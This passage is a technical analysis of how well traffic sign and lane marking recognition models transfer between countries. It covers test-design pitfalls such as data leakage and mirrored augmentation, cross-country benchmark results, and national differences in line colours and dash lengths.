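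An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 70% of the signs on the target country's roads look the same as at home, 20% are redrawn and 10% are unknown to the model. Suppose also that the model's recall is 95% on signs that look the same, 40% on redrawn signs and 0% on unknown ones.

all signs: 0.70 × 95% + 0.20 × 40% + 0.10 × 0% = 74.5%

shared classes only: (0.70 × 95% + 0.20 × 40%) / 0.90 ≈ 83%

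The model and the roads are the same in both lines. The model misreads about one sign in four on the road, but only about one in six in the test on shared classes. If the tester also drops the redrawn signs because the classes are defined by design, measured accuracy rises to 95%.

An improved result can mislead in the same way. Suppose more training doubles recall on redrawn signs to 80%. The shared-class result rises to about 92%, but the model still gets every unknown sign wrong. It is therefore better to report recall for each group separately, along with each group's share of the signs used in the average. Those shares should come from counts along real roads, because dataset builders often favour images with many signs or classes with many examples.

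Recall on signs that look the same across countries is also a useful control, because national datasets differ in their cameras as well as their signs. TT100K uses a single camera set-up, while MTSD includes images from cameras by more than 200 manufacturers. If a model trained on German data misses American stop signs, which have the same design as German ones, the likely cause is the camera, the lighting or the background. If recall is much lower on redrawn signs than on same-looking signs in the same photographs, that suggests the design is causing the extra misses.

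### The same photograph in training and test

Merging datasets from many sources can cause data leakage, where information from the test gets into the training data, because people sometimes re-upload the same photographs under another name. Riga Data Science Club's *Chinese Traffic Signs*, on the data-sharing site Kaggle, is a copy of the Chinese Traffic Sign Recognition Database with 5,998 images in 58 categories. Zhao and colleagues list a Chinese set with the same counts among their sources. Anyone who downloads both copies probably has every photograph twice. Sielemann and colleagues also mention a combined "European Dataset" that includes GTSRB. If the training data includes that combined set, a tester who holds out Germany by deleting only the GTSRB folder would leave those German photographs in.

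TS-1M puts each original image and its altered copies together in either the training set or the test set. Under that rule alone, a photograph that came from two sources with different file names could still end up in both sets.

*Do We Train on Test Data?* (2023) found that 68.6% of the test images in one licence plate dataset had a near-duplicate in the training set. It also found duplicates between datasets, which undermine any test that trains on one and tests on another. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) measured the effect on scores by deliberately leaking test images into the training data of a clean driving dataset. Two detection scores rose by more than 12% at each of the first two steps, which brought the leaked share to 10% and then 20%. When the split was already leaking, more leakage never raised them by more than 5%. The paper therefore proposes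 leaking some images on purpose as a check, because if the score barely moves, the split probably already had a leak. KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, failed this check even after exact duplicates were removed.

Two different photographs of the same sign can also cause leakage. In interviews for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), an engineer described pooling images from all vehicles and splitting them randomly, 70% for training and 30% for validation. Others had found the same place in both sets, filmed from opposite directions. A random split of GTSRB would put some of the thirty shots of a sign in each set. Testers should therefore split by physical sign or by place. Holding out a country does this automatically, since a sign stands in only one country, but re-uploaded images can still end up in both sets.

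One way to find them is perceptual hashing, which *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes for driving data. Software reduces each image to a short fingerprint that changes little when somebody resizes or compresses the file, then looks for fingerprints that nearly match. Sign crops are hard to check this way because clean photographs of two different stop signs look almost alike. Comparing whole street photographs works better where they exist, and a person should review the matches. The software should also fingerprint a mirrored version of each image, since it would otherwise miss flipped copies.

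No such check covers what a network learned before it was trained on signs. Most of the models in these tests start from public versions that others trained on general images, in some cases huge collections of captioned pictures. TS-1M's rules for holding out a country apply only to the later training on signs, so the earlier data could have included a test photograph or a drawing of the same sign.

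### Mirrored signs

Flipping training images left to right is a standard augmentation that does no harm with pictures of cats, but it turns a "turn right" sign into a "turn left" sign. Ordinary augmentation code keeps the original label, so the network learns to give both signs the same label.

In *CURE-TSR* (2017), a study of sign recognition under difficult conditions, adding flipped copies of images to the training data lowered average accuracy by more than 6.5%. Part of the drop came from confusion between "no parking", which has one diagonal bar, and "no stopping", which has two crossed bars. In the flipped copies, the "no parking" bar runs in the opposite direction, so the network learns to associate both diagonals with that sign, which makes it more like the cross on "no stopping".

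The fix is to decide class by class whether to flip the images. For GTSRB, *DARTS* (2018) flips only signs that look the same in a mirror, such as "no entry", and signs that become another valid sign. It relabels a flipped "turn right" as "turn left", for example. Sielemann and colleagues turned off random flipping. Signs with numbers or words should never be flipped.

For a border between right-hand and left-hand traffic, the list also needs signs whose mirror image has the same meaning in the other country. The German roundabout sign, a blue disc with three white arrows, shows drivers which way to go round. When the image is flipped, the arrows match those used in a country that drives on the left, and the sign still means a roundabout. The same is true of the two cars on the no-overtaking sign. A flipped copy with its old label is a correct training image for the target country, although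 it would show a nonexistent sign in a German test set. Test images are best left unflipped, because the test is meant to measure performance on real roadside signs.

### Too few signs, or signs from the wrong country

The Canadian set in the table has 204 images for 39 classes, about five per class. LISA has 1,821 images of STOP and two of SPEED LIMIT 55. When *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* combined LISA with GTSRB, it merged the yellow American signs into a single class because some had as few as 13 images. With those signs merged, a test can't show whether a model can tell a left-hand bend from a right-hand one.

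A model can get a perfect score on a small test set by luck. If its true recall is r, it recognises all of n independent signs with probability r^n. With five signs and a recall of 55%, that is 0.55^5, or about 5%, so five correct answers out of five can't rule out a model that misses nearly half the signs of that class. To show with about 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%, the model has to recognise 59 signs out of 59, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. These have to be 59 different signs, since thirty photographs of one sign provide little more evidence than a single photograph.

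Collecting 59 examples of every sign in a national catalogue is impractical, so it makes sense to do so only for the few marked as dangerous in the catalogue comparison, such as look-alikes and signs that forbid entry, and to pool the others into the groups from the calculation above. Artificial images can help with rare signs. Sielemann and colleagues made 500 for each of their 211 classes, with realistic dirt and simulated lighting and lens effects. A model that fails on these images will probably fail on the road too, but a pass still needs to be confirmed on photographs.

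A dataset can also be labeled with the wrong country. Zhao and colleagues list one source, "BritishTS", under Britain, but the dataset they cite for it is called "British Columbia traffic signs", and British Columbia is in Canada. If the photographs match that title, a test that holds out Britain removes Canadian signs from training, and one that holds out Canada leaves them in. Another source, listed under Germany, is named after CARLA, a driving simulator, and may contain no photographs of German roads. Opening twenty images from each source would take a few minutes and should catch both problems.

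## How much accuracy sign recognition loses abroad

Published measurements of the loss disagree widely. One research group tested ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on US signs in 2024 and again in 2026. The model recognised 21% of the signs in the first test and 91% in the second, although neither time had it trained on the US dataset used for testing. The gap probably comes mostly from which other countries were in the training data, so neither figure is a reliable general estimate of how well a foreign car would recognise US signs.

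"Loss" can also mean two things. Let A(s, t) be the accuracy in country t of a model that trained on country s.

drop from home = A(s, s) − A(s, t)

gap to a local model = A(t, t) − A(s, t)

The drop from home compares scores on two different sets of photographs, so it also depends on whether the foreign photographs are harder to read. The gap to a local model compares two models on the same photographs, but it requires training data from the target country. Many studies publish only A(s, t), which is not enough to calculate either measure.

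### Finding the signs

*Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives all three figures, but only for detection, the step that finds signs without naming them. The team, from the chip maker Qualcomm, trained a detector on the Zenseact Open Dataset, which covers 14 European countries, and tested it on Qualcomm's own recordings from more than 60 countries. They then trained it further on such recordings and tested it again.

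The score is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 1. It falls when the detector misses signs or draws boxes where there are no signs. The first column averages AP over ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so loosely fitting boxes also lower it. Medium signs have an area between 32 × 32 and 96 × 96 pixels.

| Training | Test | AP | AP at overlap 0.50 | AP at overlap 0.75 | AP, medium signs |
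|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 European countries | Same 14 countries | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 14 European countries | 60+ countries | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Both | 60+ countries | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The European detector scored 0.55 at home and 0.38 on the 60-country test, a drop of 0.17. The detector with local training scored 0.65 on the 60-country test, 0.27 above the European detector. This gap is larger than the drop because the 60-country test was easier than the home test for a detector trained on similar recordings. Someone who knew only the home score would have underestimated how much the European detector could gain from local training.

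The two datasets come from the same sensor configuration, so Lazar and colleagues attribute the difference to the data rather than the hardware. But the roads, the weather and the way people drew the boxes could all contribute, as well as the look of the signs. The European detector lost 0.15 at the loose threshold of 0.50 and 0.21 at 0.75, so some of the loss comes from boxes that are in roughly the right place but fit badly. Different annotation rules could produce that even if the signs looked identical. The retrained detector was also trained on more signs. But the 60 countries probably include some of the 14 European ones, which would make the average loss smaller than the loss in a wholly unfamiliar country.

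The detector combines camera images with lidar, on the assumption that signs everywhere are flat and reflective even where their colours and symbols differ, but its score still fell abroad. The paper's main result is that the finished system missed only 0.49% of signs over 221,068 driving sequences. Those sequences come from the worldwide data that Qualcomm used to develop the system, so the figure isn't an estimate of how many signs it would miss in a country new to it.

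Ertler and colleagues tested whether training on signs from around the world helps a model that is also trained on local signs. They trained one detector on general photographs and then on TT100K, a Chinese dataset. They trained a second on MTSD, Mapillary's worldwide sign dataset, and then on TT100K, with half as many passes over the Chinese images. AP at the 0.50 threshold, on a scale of 100, was 91.3 for the first detector and 97.6 for the second. For small signs, it was 84.0 and 93.1. When the system also had to classify the signs, its average over all classes rose from 89.9 to 93.4 with the detector pre-trained on MTSD, and to 95.7 when the classifier was pre-trained on MTSD as well.

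Every model in that experiment finished its training on Chinese signs, so the results don't measure how much accuracy a model loses abroad. They do show that adding a worldwide collection to the Chinese training images can help a model read Chinese signs. Some of MTSD's Asian photographs may have been taken in China, so part of this gain may come from extra local data.

### Training on two countries, testing on eight datasets

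The main experiments on naming foreign signs use ready-made crops, so missed detections don't count against the models.

CRTS, which has 46 sign classes drawn from ten datasets, is the harder of the two large benchmarks. The table gives the percentage accuracy Zhao and colleagues measured with each of their two training pairs for ResNet50 and TSCLIP, their adapted version of the public vision-language model CLIP.

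| Test set | ResNet50, trained on China and Slovenia | TSCLIP, same training | ResNet50, trained on Russia and the US | TSCLIP, same training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 60 | 87 | 65 | 93 |
| Iran | 68 | 89 | 65 | 90 |
| India | 64 | 81 | 60 | 83 |
| Turkey | 33 | 72 | 42 | 76 |
| Belgium | 74 | 79 | 68 | 71 |
| Worldwide (MTSD) | 46 | 67 | 57 | 76 |
| Russia | 57 | 81 | in training | in training |
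| United States | 21 | 54 | in training | in training |
| China | in training | in training | 72 | 94 |
| Slovenia | in training | in training | 68 | 91 |

When trained on Chinese and Slovenian signs, ResNet50 averages 52% accuracy and TSCLIP averages 77%. These averages count every image equally, so the Russian, worldwide and German sets make up three-quarters of the total. The US set makes up only 9%, so its very poor result barely affects the average.

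The six conventional networks in the experiment, trained on Chinese and Slovenian signs, recognised between 20% and 26% of the US signs. CLIP, a general model with no specific training on signs, recognised 27%, although it did far worse than all six everywhere else. Further training on the same images (ordinary fine-tuning) raised CLIP's score on the US signs to 51%. The refinements in TSCLIP added about three points, so most of the improvement over ResNet50 came from starting with CLIP.

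One likely reason for the low US score is the speed-limit sign. The US images come from the ARTS dataset, and *SignRAG* (Zhu, Sidhu et al., 2025) reports that the speed limit is the most common regulatory sign in ARTS, with 4,042 images. If all of them went into CRTS, they would make up about a quarter of its US test. China and Slovenia print the number in a red ring, so a network trained on their signs would have seen no examples linking the white rectangle used in the US to the same class. CRTS has no published per-class results to confirm this.

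Sign design doesn't explain the result in Turkey, where the signs are of the European type, like Slovenia's, yet ResNet50 recognised only 33% of them. The number of classes doesn't explain it either. The Turkish set has 43 of the 46 classes and the Indian set has 41, but ResNet50 recognised 64% of the signs in India. The Turkish photographs may be blurrier or more loosely cropped, or their labels may be less carefully matched. The sign family alone can't predict the loss in such a test, because the camera, image quality and labelling also change with the country.

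With Russian and US training, the printed average for ResNet50 is 65% instead of 52%, but much of the increase comes from how the averages are calculated. The second set of averages appears to reuse the image counts of the first experiment's test sets. Weighting each result by its own image count gives 62% for ResNet50 instead of 65%, and 85% for TSCLIP instead of the printed 81%.

The test sets also changed. The US, by far ResNet50's worst target, moved into the training data, and China, its best target in the second experiment, moved into the test data. On the six test sets that appear in both experiments, ResNet50's plain average rises only from 57.5% to 59.6%, and TSCLIP's from 79.3% to 81.6%.

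ResNet50's gain of only two points is surprising because the Russian and US sets together hold about 71,500 images, four times as many as the Chinese and Slovenian sets. Many of the Russian images show the same physical signs, though, so the difference in variety is smaller. Scores on individual test sets changed much more. ResNet50's score rose by 11 points on the worldwide set, perhaps because that set contains many American-style signs, and fell by 6 on the Belgian set once the training data no longer included Slovenian images. For a team with a fixed budget, the choice of countries may therefore matter more than the number of images.

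### Leaving one country out of a worldwide collection

Zhao and colleagues tested models on TS-1M, the collection of more than a million sign images, by holding out one target dataset at a time. Nine targets were national datasets, each removed together with its region. The tenth was the worldwide MTSD, which they removed alone. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of three models trained on the remaining signs: ResNet50, ConvNeXt (the best conventional network on average) and CLIP.

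| Test set | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 92.6 | 94.4 | 95.0 |
| Germany | 94.9 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| Iran | 91.4 | 91.9 | 94.5 |
| Turkey | 90.2 | 93.0 | 97.7 |
| Poland | 84.6 | 86.2 | 97.2 |
| Belgium | 95.1 | 95.3 | 96.2 |
| Russia | 93.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| Worldwide (MTSD) | 85.0 | 87.1 | 90.6 |
| Slovenia | 85.0 | 93.0 | 94.4 |
| United States | 90.7 | 95.2 | 95.5 |
| Average, weighted by test images | 89.0 | 91.4 | 93.5 |

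All 19 models in the comparison averaged above 87%. The Turkish result also narrows down the puzzle from CRTS. ResNet50 recognised 90% of Turkish signs without having trained on any, so most of the photographs must be legible and most of the labels consistent, at least in the images that TS-1M uses.

CLIP came first on every target except Germany. The other three vision-language models, BLIP, BLIP-2 and LLaVA, averaged about 90%, a little below ConvNeXt, which uses no text, so a vision-language model won't necessarily do well abroad. Zhao and colleagues caution that CLIP also differs from the other models in its architecture and earlier training data, so its lead can't be credited to text alone.

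These averages can't be compared directly with scores on the ordinary TS-1M test to measure the drop from home, because the two tests use different mixtures of images. In the ordinary test, every source contributes to both training and test. ResNet50 scored 92.6% there and CLIP 95.3%, which would put the drops at 3.6 and 1.8 points. But the same calculation would give ResNet50 a negative loss on German and Belgian signs, because it scored higher on them without training on signs from those countries than it did on the ordinary test.

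A home score is easy to find only for Germany. In their earlier paper on CRTS, Zhao and colleagues mention a small network with near-perfect accuracy on GTSRB, the German dataset. If that means 99%, ResNet50's 94.9% is about four points lower, with about five times as many errors. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different class lists.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The two results differ most obviously in their training data. With China and Slovenia as the only sources, ResNet50's training data included no American-style signs. In TS-1M, removing the US still leaves a small Canadian dataset, a Brazilian one and MTSD's photographs from Oceania and South America, where yellow diamonds are common. ResNet50 therefore reached 91% in the US after training on many of the designs used there. The 21% result is closer to the situation of a European manufacturer without such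 data.

It is also unclear whether all US images were removed. Zhao and colleagues state that images from the target's region must be removed, but they don't define "region" or explain how they determined the country of each photograph in mixed sources such as MTSD. Any remaining US photographs would make the test easier.

Duplicate photographs are another possible cause, since the paper and its supplement describe no search for the same photograph in two sources. A short calculation limits how much this could matter. Suppose that a share d of the test images also occurs in the training data and that the model gets all of those right. Its accuracy on the remaining images is then

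accuracy on new images = (A − d) / (1 − d)

where A is the measured accuracy. For ResNet50 on the US set, A is 0.907. If a fifth of the test images were duplicates, its accuracy on new ones would be 88%. To bring it down to the 21% from CRTS, 88% of the test images would have to be duplicates. Leakage on that scale is hard to believe, so duplicates may have raised the TS-1M scores by a few points but can't explain most of the difference.

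The class lists also differ, but this should have made TS-1M harder, since it has 454 classes instead of 46 and a model with more labels to choose from has more chances to go wrong. Whether the test includes signs that exist only in the target country matters more. The supplement doesn't give the number of target classes that are missing from the training data, but the scores limit the share of test images that can belong to them. A conventional classifier almost never picks a label for which it saw no training images, so its accuracy can't be much higher than the share of test images whose class it has seen. ConvNeXt got 95.2% on the US set, so at most about 5% of those test images can belong to classes that were missing from its training.

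That is a small share, given how many signs are unique to the US. Either other countries supplied examples of nearly all the common ones, or the researchers dropped many US-only signs when they matched the classes. If they dropped them, the 95% would apply only to signs that the US shares with other countries.

The German results may show such a limit. The 15 networks that don't use text all scored between 94.1% and 95.0% on German signs, even though the largest has nearly 40 times as many parameters as the smaller ones. On Slovenian signs, the same 15 ranged from 83% to 93%. Because weak and strong networks score almost the same on German signs, their remaining errors probably have a common cause, such as a group of German signs that the other countries' data lacks or labels differently.

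On Polish signs, the networks that don't use text scored between 85% and 88%, while CLIP scored 97% and LLaVA 96%. CLIP and LLaVA can use the words in a class name, which might help them with signs that are rare or missing in the training data. But BLIP also uses class names and scored only 86%, so this explanation is at best incomplete.

The training recipe also differed between the two benchmarks. ResNet50 trained for 100 passes with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) of 0.0001 for CRTS, and for 40 passes with a rate starting at 0.1 for TS-1M. The test images also differ, because CRTS keeps only those that fit its 46 classes. To measure how much the choice of countries matters, researchers could keep TS-1M's recipe, class list and test images but limit the training data to China and Slovenia. If accuracy on the US set then fell to near 21%, the missing countries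 would be the main cause.

### Separating the country from the photograph

Neither benchmark keeps the camera constant across countries. In TS-1M, small image size lowers accuracy slightly more than going abroad appears to. On crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, with no country held out, ResNet50's accuracy was 87.7%, 4.9 points below its result on the full test, and CLIP lost 2.2 points. The losses calculated above for going abroad were 3.6 and 1.8 points. If one country's dataset contains more distant signs, part of its low score will come from distance rather than unfamiliar designs.

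The choice of network can affect accuracy as much as the choice of country. On Slovenian signs, ConvNeXt beat ResNet50 by 8 points, while ConvNeXt's own results for Germany and Slovenia differ by less than 2. Someone who tested only ResNet50 would conclude that Slovenia is a difficult country for a camera, which ConvNeXt's results don't support. A manufacturer therefore can't estimate its model's accuracy abroad by subtracting another model's loss from its home score.

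Both benchmarks report their foreign results as overall accuracy, without recall for each class. In TS-1M's ordinary test, ResNet50's average recall over all classes on the small crops was 77.7%, ten points below its accuracy, because it did worse on the rarer classes. If the same happens abroad, a model with 91% accuracy could have much lower recall on a few signs that forbid entry or require drivers to give way.

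A more informative test would film both countries with the same car and camera, and train one model on each country. Running both models in both countries gives four scores:

| | Test in country 1 | Test in country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in country 1 | A(1, 1) | A(1, 2) |
| Trained in country 2 | A(2, 1) | A(2, 2) |

If both models do badly in country 2, its photographs are probably harder. If each does well at home and badly abroad, the sign designs or labels are more likely the cause. Measuring recall on signs that look the same in both countries, the control described earlier, would help tell these causes apart. Lazar and colleagues come closest to this comparison, with three scores from the same sensors, but they measured only whether their detector found the signs.

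### General multimodal models

Large general-purpose models that accept pictures and text are trained on data from all over the internet, so they have no single source country, but they may still know some countries' signs better than others. *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested several of these models on zero-shot recognition, naming signs without having trained on labelled examples of them. The figures are percentages of signs named correctly at the first attempt, averaged over five runs.

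| Test set | GPT-4V | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with added descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 81 | 89 | 93 |
| Belgium | 70 | 83 | 88 |
| China | 72 | 74 | 97 |
| Sapporo, Japan | 32 | 57 | 89 |
| Yokohama, Japan | 22 | 49 | 85 |

GPT-4o recognised nearly nine in ten German signs but only about half of those from Yokohama. Part of that difference may come from the class names Gan and colleagues used for the Japanese signs, rather than from what the model could see. The names include "No turns 6" and "Lane usage 2", which nobody could match to a picture without a key. For Yokohama, the right answer was among GPT-4o's first five guesses 83% of the time, which also suggests that it often recognised the general kind of sign but picked the wrong variant.

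For the results in the last column, the model first described a clean drawing of each sign, including its shape, colours and parts, and then used these descriptions to identify the signs in the photographs. This alone raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 57% to 86% in Sapporo and from 49% to 82% in Yokohama. The remaining gains came from describing the street scene and the differences between similar signs. With all three kinds of description, the gap between the German and Yokohama scores shrank from 40 percentage points to 8.

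These scores are from 2024 and are a poor guide to how current models perform. GPT-4o already scored at least 25 points higher than GPT-4V in both Japanese cities.

The way a test asks for answers can affect accuracy more than the model's age. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash clean drawings of 303 regulatory signs from Ohio's manual and asked for a direct identification. Both models got fewer than 10% right. These scores don't show that they read signs worse than GPT-4o read German ones, because the test may have required official codes such as R2-1, which the researchers' own system gives as answers. If so, it mostly measured whether the two models had memorised Ohio's numbering.

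When the system could look up the closest entries in a database of the Ohio signs, it identified 96% of the clean drawings and 82% of 181 signs filmed along 72 miles of Ohio roads. The five candidates from the database included the right sign 96% of the time on the road, so most of the errors there happened in the final choice between similar signs. The test covered only one US state, so it doesn't measure how accuracy differs between countries.

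Signs with several parts remained difficult for some later models. *SignReasoner* (2026) tested models on complex signs, including direction and lane signs, without giving them extra training. The best, InternVL3-78B, scored 68% on describing the signs, while a model from the same family with about a tenth as many parameters scored 54%.

The vision-language models in the TS-1M comparison also did badly without sign training. Given only the class names, CLIP recognised 7% of the images in the ordinary test and LLaVA recognised 11%. After training on signs, both exceeded 94%. CLIP's good results abroad in the earlier table therefore depend on training with a large collection of signs from other countries.

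Measuring how well a current multimodal model handles a particular country's signs requires running it on photographs from that country. The test should include a drawing or description of every sign on the list, because otherwise a low score may only mean that the model didn't recognize the names.

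## Lane markings: what differs and what lane detectors lose

Almost every country paints pale lines on dark roads, so a lane detector trained abroad will usually recognise them, but their meaning varies more between countries. In Norway, a solid yellow line in the middle of the road separates opposing traffic. In Japan, it means drivers may not cross it to overtake, and in Germany it marks a temporary layout at roadworks. Published experiments measure how well detectors find lines in another country's images, but hardly ever whether they interpret them correctly.

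### White or yellow

The Vienna Convention allows white or yellow for painted markings, and blue for restricted parking places. A country that uses both white and yellow must give all markings of the same class the same colour. This wording comes from UNECE's 2007 edition of the treaty texts, so anyone applying it now should check it against the 2026 rewrite.

A 1973 Protocol on Road Markings limits the European countries that join it to white, except for lines and zigzags that forbid or restrict stopping and parking, which may be yellow. In July 2007, the Protocol had 24 parties, including Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden, but not Norway or the United Kingdom. Austria and Switzerland opted out of the white rule. Finland reserved the right to paint the solid line between opposing directions yellow, but switched to white as part of its 2020 reform.

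In the United States, yellow lines separate opposing directions and mark the left-hand edge of a one-way carriageway. White lines separate lanes going the same way and mark the right-hand edge. These rules are in *Markings* (2023), part of the Federal Highway Administration's MUTCD. Hawkins (2000), in *Evolution of the U.S. Pavement Marking System*, dates the yellow centre line to the manual's 1971 edition. The 1961 edition used white centre lines on ordinary two-lane roads and yellow where overtaking was forbidden, much as Japan does today.

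| Country | Between opposing directions | Between lanes going the same way | Other uses of yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yellow | White | Left edge of a one-way carriageway |
| Norway | Yellow | White | Left edge on divided roads |
| Japan | White, or yellow where drivers must not cross it to overtake | White, or yellow where they must not change lanes | At the kerb: no parking, or no stopping |
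| Germany | White | White | Temporary lines at roadworks |
| United Kingdom | White | White | Waiting restrictions at the kerb, box junctions |

The Convention requires temporary markings at roadworks to be a different colour from the permanent ones, and drivers must follow the temporary ones. Germany uses yellow, and *Virtual Windshields* (2014) describes the same practice in Portugal. Norway's permanent markings already use both white and yellow, so temporary ones there need a third colour. Britain marks temporary lane layouts with fluorescent green-yellow studs. The American manual allows yellow, white, red, blue and purple markings but reserves none of them for roadworks. Japan isn't bound by the Convention, so a tester should check recent images of Japanese roadworks.

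### Solid, broken and double lines

Countries that use the same colour can still give the same line pattern different meanings. Under the Convention, drivers must not cross a solid line, and two solid lines side by side mean the same as one. In the US, a single solid white line between lanes only discourages crossing, while a double one prohibits it. A German-trained system that never crosses a solid white lane line would therefore be too strict in the US, and a US-trained system might illegally cross one in Germany.

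Edge lines are often solid too, but the Convention exempts them from the no-crossing rule, so the system has to determine a line's lateral position on the road before it can interpret the line.

European countries also use a broken line with long strokes and short gaps to warn that a solid line or a hazard is coming. The Protocol recommends strokes two to four times as long as the gaps for this warning, and the reverse for ordinary lane lines. A classifier with only the labels "solid" and "broken" would correctly identify the line as one drivers may cross but would miss the warning. The nearest American equivalent, a dotted line with 3-foot strokes and 9-foot gaps, means that the lane's function is about to change, for example that it will become an exit lane.

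Lane markings differ even between the US and Canada. The MUTCD forbids a single solid yellow line as the centre line of a two-way road, so an American system that detects one can infer that it is on a one-way carriageway. In Canada, a single solid yellow line may have oncoming traffic on the other side. *Vision-Language Truck Driving Advisories Grounded in Provincial Rules and Forecast Risks* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks up the provincial rule for each line it detects. For a solid yellow line on the left, it retrieved a ban on crossing or passing for Quebec and New Brunswick, but a passage about the left edge of a divided highway for Nova Scotia.

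### Width and dash length in pixels

Line widths differ little. The Convention recommends at least 10 centimetres, the American standard is 4 to 6 inches (10 to 15 centimetres), and ordinary lane lines on German motorways are 15 centimetres wide. With the camera from the earlier examples (focal length 1,500 pixels), a 10-centimetre line spans 5 pixels at 30 metres and a 15-centimetre line spans 7.5.

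Dash lengths vary far more. The American manual recommends 10-foot dashes and 30-foot gaps. Dashes on German motorways are twice as long. Hawkins records that the American pattern replaced 15-foot dashes and 25-foot gaps in 1978.

Because the camera looks along the road at a shallow angle, a stroke appears much shorter than it is. If the camera is h metres above a flat road, a stroke of length L that starts Z metres ahead has this height in the image:

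height in pixels = f × h × (1/Z − 1/(Z + L))

The last two columns assume a camera 1.4 metres above the road.

| Lane line on a fast road | Stroke | Gap | Share painted | Stroke height at 30 m | Stroke height at 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.0 m | 9.1 m | 25% | 6.5 px | 1.7 px |
| Germany | 6 m | 12 m | 33% | 11.7 px | 3.2 px |
| United Kingdom | 2 m | 7 m | 22% | 4.4 px | 1.1 px |
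| Japan | 8 m | 12 m | 40% | 14.7 px | 4.1 px |

At 60 metres, a British lane dash is about one pixel high in the image and a Japanese one about four. A detector trained on Japanese expressways may therefore lose British lane lines at shorter distances than its score on Japanese roads suggests, even in good light and with fresh paint. This prediction is based on geometry alone and still needs testing on British roads.

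Some software uses the legal dash length directly. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) describes a mapping system that finds markings in laser scans and looks up the country and road type in OpenStreetMap. It calls a line dashed if more than half of its strokes are within 10% of the legal length. If that test is inconclusive, the system checks whether the average distance between stroke centres is within 10% of the legal value. With German motorway settings, it would accept strokes of 5.4 to 6.6 metres and spacings of 16.2 to 19.8 metres. American lines, with 3-metre strokes every 12.2 metres, would fail both tests. Because the rule is explicit, this can be fixed by switching to the American values at the border. A neural network may have learned a similar dependence on dash length, but nobody can look it up or edit it.

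### Studs, words and symbols

Lane lines needn't be painted. The Convention allows any equally effective method, and for many years California marked lanes with rows of round ceramic bumps called Botts' dots. At 30 metres, a 10-centimetre dot is 5 pixels wide but less than a pixel high if it lies nearly flat. A detector trained on long strokes may therefore find no line.

Studs and reflectors can also differ in meaning between countries. The European agreement that supplements the Convention allows red reflectors along the edge of the carriageway on the driver's own side, and Britain uses red studs there. In the US, red raised markers usually face wrong-way drivers and mark a road or lane they must not enter. On a British motorway at night, an American system that recognised red studs could therefore wrongly classify itself as driving against the traffic.

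Painted symbols cause similar problems. In the US, a white diamond on the road marks a lane reserved for certain vehicles, such as cars with several occupants, but in Japan it warns of a pedestrian crossing ahead. The Convention allows bus lanes to be marked with either the word BUS or just the letter A.

Road crews stretch painted words along the road because drivers see them at a shallow angle. Under the Protocol, letters should be at least 1.6 metres long where traffic approaches at up to 60 km/h, and at least 2.5 metres long on faster roads. Twenty metres ahead of the example camera, letters of these lengths are about 8 and 12 pixels high in the image. American road crews put the first word of a message nearest to the driver, so PED XING (pedestrian crossing) appears in the image with XING above PED. Text-recognition software that reads from top to bottom will reverse the words.

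### Finding the line and interpreting it

These differences affect two tasks. The first is locating the line, and the second is deciding what it means, especially whether the car may cross it and whether traffic beyond it is oncoming. In their survey of road perception, Zhao and colleagues likewise separate lane detection, which they class as geometry, from the recognition of markings that carry rules.

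Colour matters little for the first task because a detector can find a line by its brightness. Take a white line with red, green and blue values of 220 each, a yellow one with 220, 180 and 50, and dark asphalt with 90 each. A standard formula for brightness is

brightness = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

This gives 220 for the white line, 177 for the yellow one and 90 for the asphalt. Yellow has a third less contrast than white, but both stand out clearly against the asphalt. On pale concrete with a brightness of 175, the white line is still 45 units brighter than the surface, but the yellow one is only 2 units brighter, so a detector needs colour to find it. The MUTCD lets road agencies add black markings to increase the contrast on light surfaces.

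For the second task, colour may be the only clue. A white broken line and a yellow broken line can have identical shapes, yet in the US only the yellow one has oncoming traffic on the other side. The older *Ego-Lane Analysis System (ELAS)* (2018) counts a pixel as yellow if its hue is between 30 and 50 degrees and its saturation and brightness are both between 31% and 78%. If fewer than half of a line's pixels pass, it calls the line white. Yellow paint that has faded to a saturation of 25% would fail this test, so the system would call the line white, and on a US road a car relying on that label would mistake the oncoming lane for one in its own direction.

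Lane datasets often separate the two tasks as well. For *LineNet* (2018), annotators drew each broken line as one continuous curve and recorded its colour and pattern in a separate label. A network trained only on the curves isn't trained to recognise the dashes, except as evidence of where the line runs.

At roadworks on German motorways, yellow temporary lines override the white permanent ones, which may still be visible and may cross them diagonally. A detector that ignores colour could find every line accurately and still follow the wrong pair. A detector trained on American data is unlikely to learn this rule, because temporary lines in the US normally keep the ordinary colours. A German system that applies the rule too broadly might treat an ordinary American road as roadworks and discard the white edge line.

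### One yellow broken line, two classifiers

When a car in the US approaches a broken yellow line in the middle of a two-lane road, a classifier trained in the US labels the line "yellow broken". The car's planner then looks up the label's meaning, which is that traffic on the other side is oncoming and the car may cross the line to overtake when the way is clear.

The other classifier was trained in Japan, where yellow lines on the carriageway are normally solid and a broken yellow line is used at the kerb to forbid parking. Suppose its labels for lines on the carriageway are "white broken", "white solid" and "yellow solid". The image matches "white broken" in pattern and "yellow solid" in colour. If the raw scores for the three labels are 2.0, 0.2 and 1.6, softmax converts them to probabilities of about 54%, 9% and 37%.

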